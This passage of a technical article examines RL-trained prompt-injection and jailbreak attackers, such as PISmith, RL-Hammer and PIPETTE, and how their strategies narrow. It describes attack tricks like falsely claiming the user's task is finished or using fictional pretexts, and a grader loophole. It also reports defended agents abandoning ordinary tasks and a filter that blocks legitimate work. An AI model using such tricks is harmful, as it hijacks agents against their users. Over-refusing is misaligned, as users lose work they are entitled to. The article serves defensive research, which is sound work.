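| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

Suppose the first success comes from an injection claiming that the user's task is already finished. The update makes that claim more likely and the other three ideas less likely, even if they would have worked on a different task. Soon two attempts in four make the claim, and then three. If the fourth attempt tries something new and fails, its advantage is −1.73, the largest penalty in the table. Once all four attempts succeed with the same trick, every advantage is zero, so the update does nothing to encourage a different one.

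Yin and colleagues designed PISmith to counter an early form of this collapse, in which the attacker overfits to its first few successes. PISmith adds a bonus for less predictable text and multiplies the advantage of rare successes by up to five. A multiplier of 3 would raise the +1.73 to +5.2. This helps the attacker learn from scarce successes, but it may entrench the first trick that works. The bonus for unpredictable text shrinks as the success rate rises, so it encourages less exploration once the attacker has found something that works.

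Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three runs that trained a jailbreak attacker and a defender together. After 24 updates, the attacks' spread in meaning had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original level. Meanwhile, the share of harmful requests on which the first attack worked rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava looked for when the narrowing begins. From the first update, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general. In one run, attacks with the most common four-word opening had positive average advantages between updates 9 and 14. From update 17 their average was near zero, while attacks with other openings had clearly negative averages. The table above shows the same shift, with training first rewarding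 the trick and later penalising the alternatives.

By the end of that run, 83% to 88% of the attacks used the same opening. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks that used other openings, so the attacker had largely abandoned strategies that worked nearly as well.

The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen. It kept 50% of its spread after 12 updates, compared with 89% when the defender also learned, but by update 24 the figures were 52% and 55%. An updating defender therefore seems to delay the narrowing but not prevent it. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders partly for this reason. Tava ran each condition only once, and two runs with identical settings differed by 16 points after two updates, so some of the delay may be due to chance.

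### Why varied wording does not mean varied strategies

An obvious remedy is to reward attacks for being different from one another. Wen and colleagues tried four such rewards with RL-Hammer. The attacker model raised its diversity scores by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant text, and rarely found new strategies. One strategy it learned was so general that a person could paste the same sentences around any malicious goal without using the trained model.

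These rewards fail because they compare whole texts. Names, account numbers and filler make up much of an injection, so two injections can share almost no words and still use the same trick, such as claiming that the user's task is finished. Rewording a trick that works is also much easier than inventing a new one, and it earns the diversity reward without risking the reward for success.

Tava's data show that comparing wording can reveal little about how similar attacks are. Attacks on the same request shared hardly any three-word sequences at the start of training, and this barely changed while most of the attacks converged on one opening. Thousands of successful attacks can therefore be less varied than they seem, and Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that it is fair to ask how many are really the same attack.

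Microsoft researchers tested two other remedies in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, their June 2026 study of jailbreaks. One was a bonus, modelled on PISmith's, for unpredictable text. The other, OPEFO, adjusts each update to keep the text about equally unpredictable throughout training. In the study, the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the target model answers harmfully.

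| | No remedy | Bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Overlap in wording | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With no remedy or with OPEFO, the attacker nearly always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also cited documentaries and training courses, but every attack still relied on a fictional or professional pretext. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent.

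Rewards based on the text can sometimes help. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that rewarding attacks for differing in meaning from a reference set raised the success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task and lowered it slightly on familiar ones. But with other training settings, the same reward made training collapse completely.

### PIPETTE's dictionary of attack strategies

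PIPETTE tries to measure the strategy directly:

1. A small language model reads each successful attack and writes a general explanation of how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An attack that combines several tricks gets several explanations.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers, so that explanations with similar meanings have similar lists.
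3. An algorithm finds 32 basic lists that can approximately rebuild all the others, using only a few at a time. These form the dictionary.
4. A language model names each entry after the explanations that contribute most to it. One entry, for example, covers injections that disguise the attacker's goal as an ordinary item on the agent's task list.
5. For each new attack, the system picks the five entries that best match it, and a larger language model grades how fully they account for it. The result is a score $E$ from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

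The attacker then earns an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{new}} = s\,(1 - E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the old entries, so returning to an earlier trick earns little.

Suppose four attacks all succeed, three with a familiar trick ($E$ = 0.75) and one with a new strategy ($E$ = 0). The ordinary reward gives them all an advantage of zero. The extra rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 1. PIPETTE computes the advantages from these extra rewards separately and gives them half weight, so the new strategy gets +0.87 and each familiar attack gets −0.29.

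The formula is less helpful if the new strategy fails. The extra rewards are then 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these small differences, and the failed attempt gets −0.87 in addition to its ordinary −1.73. PIPETTE encourages a new strategy only after it has worked, and discourages failed experiments more strongly than before. Like PISmith, it also gives a bonus for unpredictable text, which may offset the added penalty.

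The grading rules also leave a loophole. The grader breaks an attack into parts, gives critical parts twice the weight of others, and lowers the grade if the dictionary misses a critical part. If an attack has three critical parts and one minor part, the dictionary can cover 5/7 of its weight and the attack can still get the lowest grade, which earns the full reward for novelty. An attacker might learn to earn this reward by adding one unusual critical part to a familiar attack.

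Even so, PIPETTE's attacks seem to have been more varied. He and colleagues tested how well each attacker's dictionary accounted for the ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's score stopped improving after the first two dictionaries. But ChatInject is only one family of attacks, and the measure is the same one PIPETTE trains with.

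The results after training are more convincing. Agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest worst-case rate in all four set-ups, with 8, 1, 4 and 2 of the 40 cases broken (in the order of the earlier table). PIPETTE also collected the most attacks from Qwen3-4B (8,299), so a large collection did no harm when the attacks were varied.

The dictionary may not be the only reason PIPETTE's collection was more varied, though. PIPETTE trained on 12 tasks per step, while the other two attackers trained on four. Over 250 steps, that gave it 3,000 task visits instead of 1,000, which alone could have increased the variety. Running PIPETTE without the novelty reward would separate the two effects, but He and colleagues do not report such a test.

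### How far the dictionary explains an attack

The dictionary is an explanation tool in a broad sense, because it describes attacks in words a developer can read and it guides training. But it is not an attribution, because PIPETTE's explanations come from a separate language model that classifies the trick in each attack, and the agent might have obeyed for some other reason.

Developers could check an explanation by deleting the passage it cites and running the attack again. If the attack still works, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete. He and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not compared the grader's scores with human judgements. The score is best read as a measure of how familiar an attack looks to another language model.

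### How whole-task rewards can teach an agent to give up

An agent can resist every injection by abandoning its task whenever the data look suspicious. To try to prevent this, He and colleagues used a reward of 1 if the agent finishes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. But an agent that gives up gets the same 0 as one that is hijacked, and the reward does not show which step went wrong.

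Suppose an agent takes nine correct steps and then obeys an injection at the tenth. If other attempts in its group succeeded, all ten steps get the same negative advantage. The update then discourages both the mistake and the correct steps, such as opening the email and calling the right tools. After many such updates, the agent may learn to stop early.

The table shows the share of 97 ordinary tasks, with no attack present, that each agent finished.

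| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 40% |
| Supervised, RL-Hammer's attacks | 49% | 15% |
| Supervised, PISmith's attacks | 54% | 16% |
| Supervised, PIPETTE's attacks | 59% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer's attacks | 55% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning, PISmith's attacks | 61% | 26% |
| Reinforcement learning, PIPETTE's attacks | 60% | 35% |
| Full PIPETTE | 65% | 41% |

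Some of the low attack success rates came with poor performance on ordinary tasks. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama-8B agent fell to the most successful attack in only 6 of 40 cases, but it finished only 15 of 97 ordinary tasks.

The table also complicates the main comparison, because the Qwen3-4B agent trained by reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks was harder to hijack than the one trained on PISmith's but finished six fewer ordinary tasks. It may have been harder to hijack partly because it was less likely to complete any task, including an attacker's. He and colleagues do not count separately how often the agents gave up and how often they failed in other ways, so giving up is a likely but unmeasured cause of the lost tasks.

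### Rewarding individual tokens

The full PIPETTE system trains the agent in two further ways. First, the agent learns to check in writing, before it acts, whether the latest data contain an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. A language model grades these checks.

Second, PIPETTE scores each token, a word or part of a word, that the agent writes. During training the developers know exactly which text is the injection, so they can ask the model how likely it would have been to write a token $y$ if someone had told it to ignore that text, and how likely if someone had told it to obey. The token's score is

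$$r_{\text{token}} = \log\frac{p(y \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(y \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

Suppose a token that begins an unauthorised payment has a probability of 0.02 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Its score is log(0.02/0.40), or about −3. PIPETTE limits scores to between −2 and 2 and multiplies them by 0.1, so the token's advantage falls by 0.2, ignoring a small correction for the average score. A token that begins a useful step, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, has a score of about 0.7, so its advantage rises by 0.07. If the whole run has an advantage of −0.58, the harmful token ends up at −0.78 and the useful one at −0.51, so training still discourages the useful step, but less than the harmful one.

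He and colleagues added these parts one at a time to Qwen3-4B, using PIPETTE's attacks throughout. The first two columns come from 420 cases, each with one ChatInject attack.

| Training | Attack success rate | User's task finished under attack | Ordinary tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Whole-task reward | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With written checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
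| With checks and token scores | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The whole-task reward accounts for nearly all the gain in resistance. The written checks mainly help the agent finish the user's task despite an attack. The token scores seem to help with ordinary tasks, but the gain is only four tasks out of 97 and could be due to chance.

Measuring utility under attack reveals when a defence stops attacks by blocking too much. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any data it flags, let through only 0.24% of ChatInject attacks, but its agent finished 16% of the users' tasks, compared with 58% for PIPETTE's agent.

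### Attackers who keep trying

The next table shows results against the two iterating attackers on the 40 difficult cases. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also retrain the model. The original GPT-OSS-20B already had some training against injections.

| Model | Defence | TAP success | GENETIC success | User's task finished under GENETIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
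| Llama-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original training | 50% | 92.5% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% | 82.5% |

PIPETTE did best on every model, and GENETIC succeeded against it in at most 4 of 40 cases. An agent can finish both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so a high figure in the last column does not mean the agent was safe.

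These tests probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The model that wrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions didn't mention PIPETTE, so it revised its attacks over repeated attempts without knowing about the defence. An attacker who knew about the written checks could try to make an injected action appear to serve the user's request. If that worked only on agents that rely on the checks, the defence would have introduced the weakness.

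PIPETTE also runs only one round of attacks, against the original model, before training the agent. He et al. acknowledge that one round cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened agent. In the Go experiments, newly trained attackers beat repaired programs that had stopped the old attacks.

### Stronger attackers can still help

The Microsoft study shows that the success of attacks is separate from their variety. It trained the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B, against attacker models of two sizes. The table gives attack success rates on three collections of jailbreaks, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the defender answered.

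| Training attacker | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% |

The larger attacker succeeded more often and produced a more resistant defender, although that defender refused more harmless requests. A higher attack success rate is therefore not harmful in itself.

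A lack of variety in the training attacks may still have limited the benefit. Training against the larger attacker cut the attack success rate by 75% on HarmBench but by only 39% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people wrote in a very different style from the attacker's. The researchers suggest that the attacker's lack of variety explains the difference. An earlier co-training method, AdvGame, reduced the DAN rate to 10.3% on the same model, so the model could be made much more resistant. Neither comparison isolates the effect of variety, because the attackers and training methods also differed in other ways.

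### Less improved or newly vulnerable?

For Qwen3-4B, "weaker" probably means worse than another defender but still better than no defence. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because at least one fixed attack had hijacked the undefended model in each. After the model was trained on PISmith's attacks, no single attack method succeeded in more than 19.

Those two counts are not directly comparable, since the first combines several attacks and the second gives the worst of three. But ChatInject alone hijacked the undefended model in 46% of all 420 AgentDojo cases, and its rate on cases chosen for their weakness was probably higher. The agent trained on PISmith's attacks therefore most likely improved, but less than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

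The effect of training on Llama-8B is less clear. Without a defence, TAP succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases and GENETIC in 7. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's or PISmith's attacks, the most successful of the three attack methods succeeded in 10 or 11. If that method was GENETIC, training may have made the agent easier to hijack. If it was ChatInject, which had succeeded in 30% of the 420 cases against the undefended model, training may have helped slightly or made little difference.

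Researchers could settle this by taking every attack that broke a trained agent and replaying it on the original model. Any attack that fails on the original model would point to a weakness that training introduced. One replay of each attack should be enough, because the agents in these experiments always choose their most likely next token.
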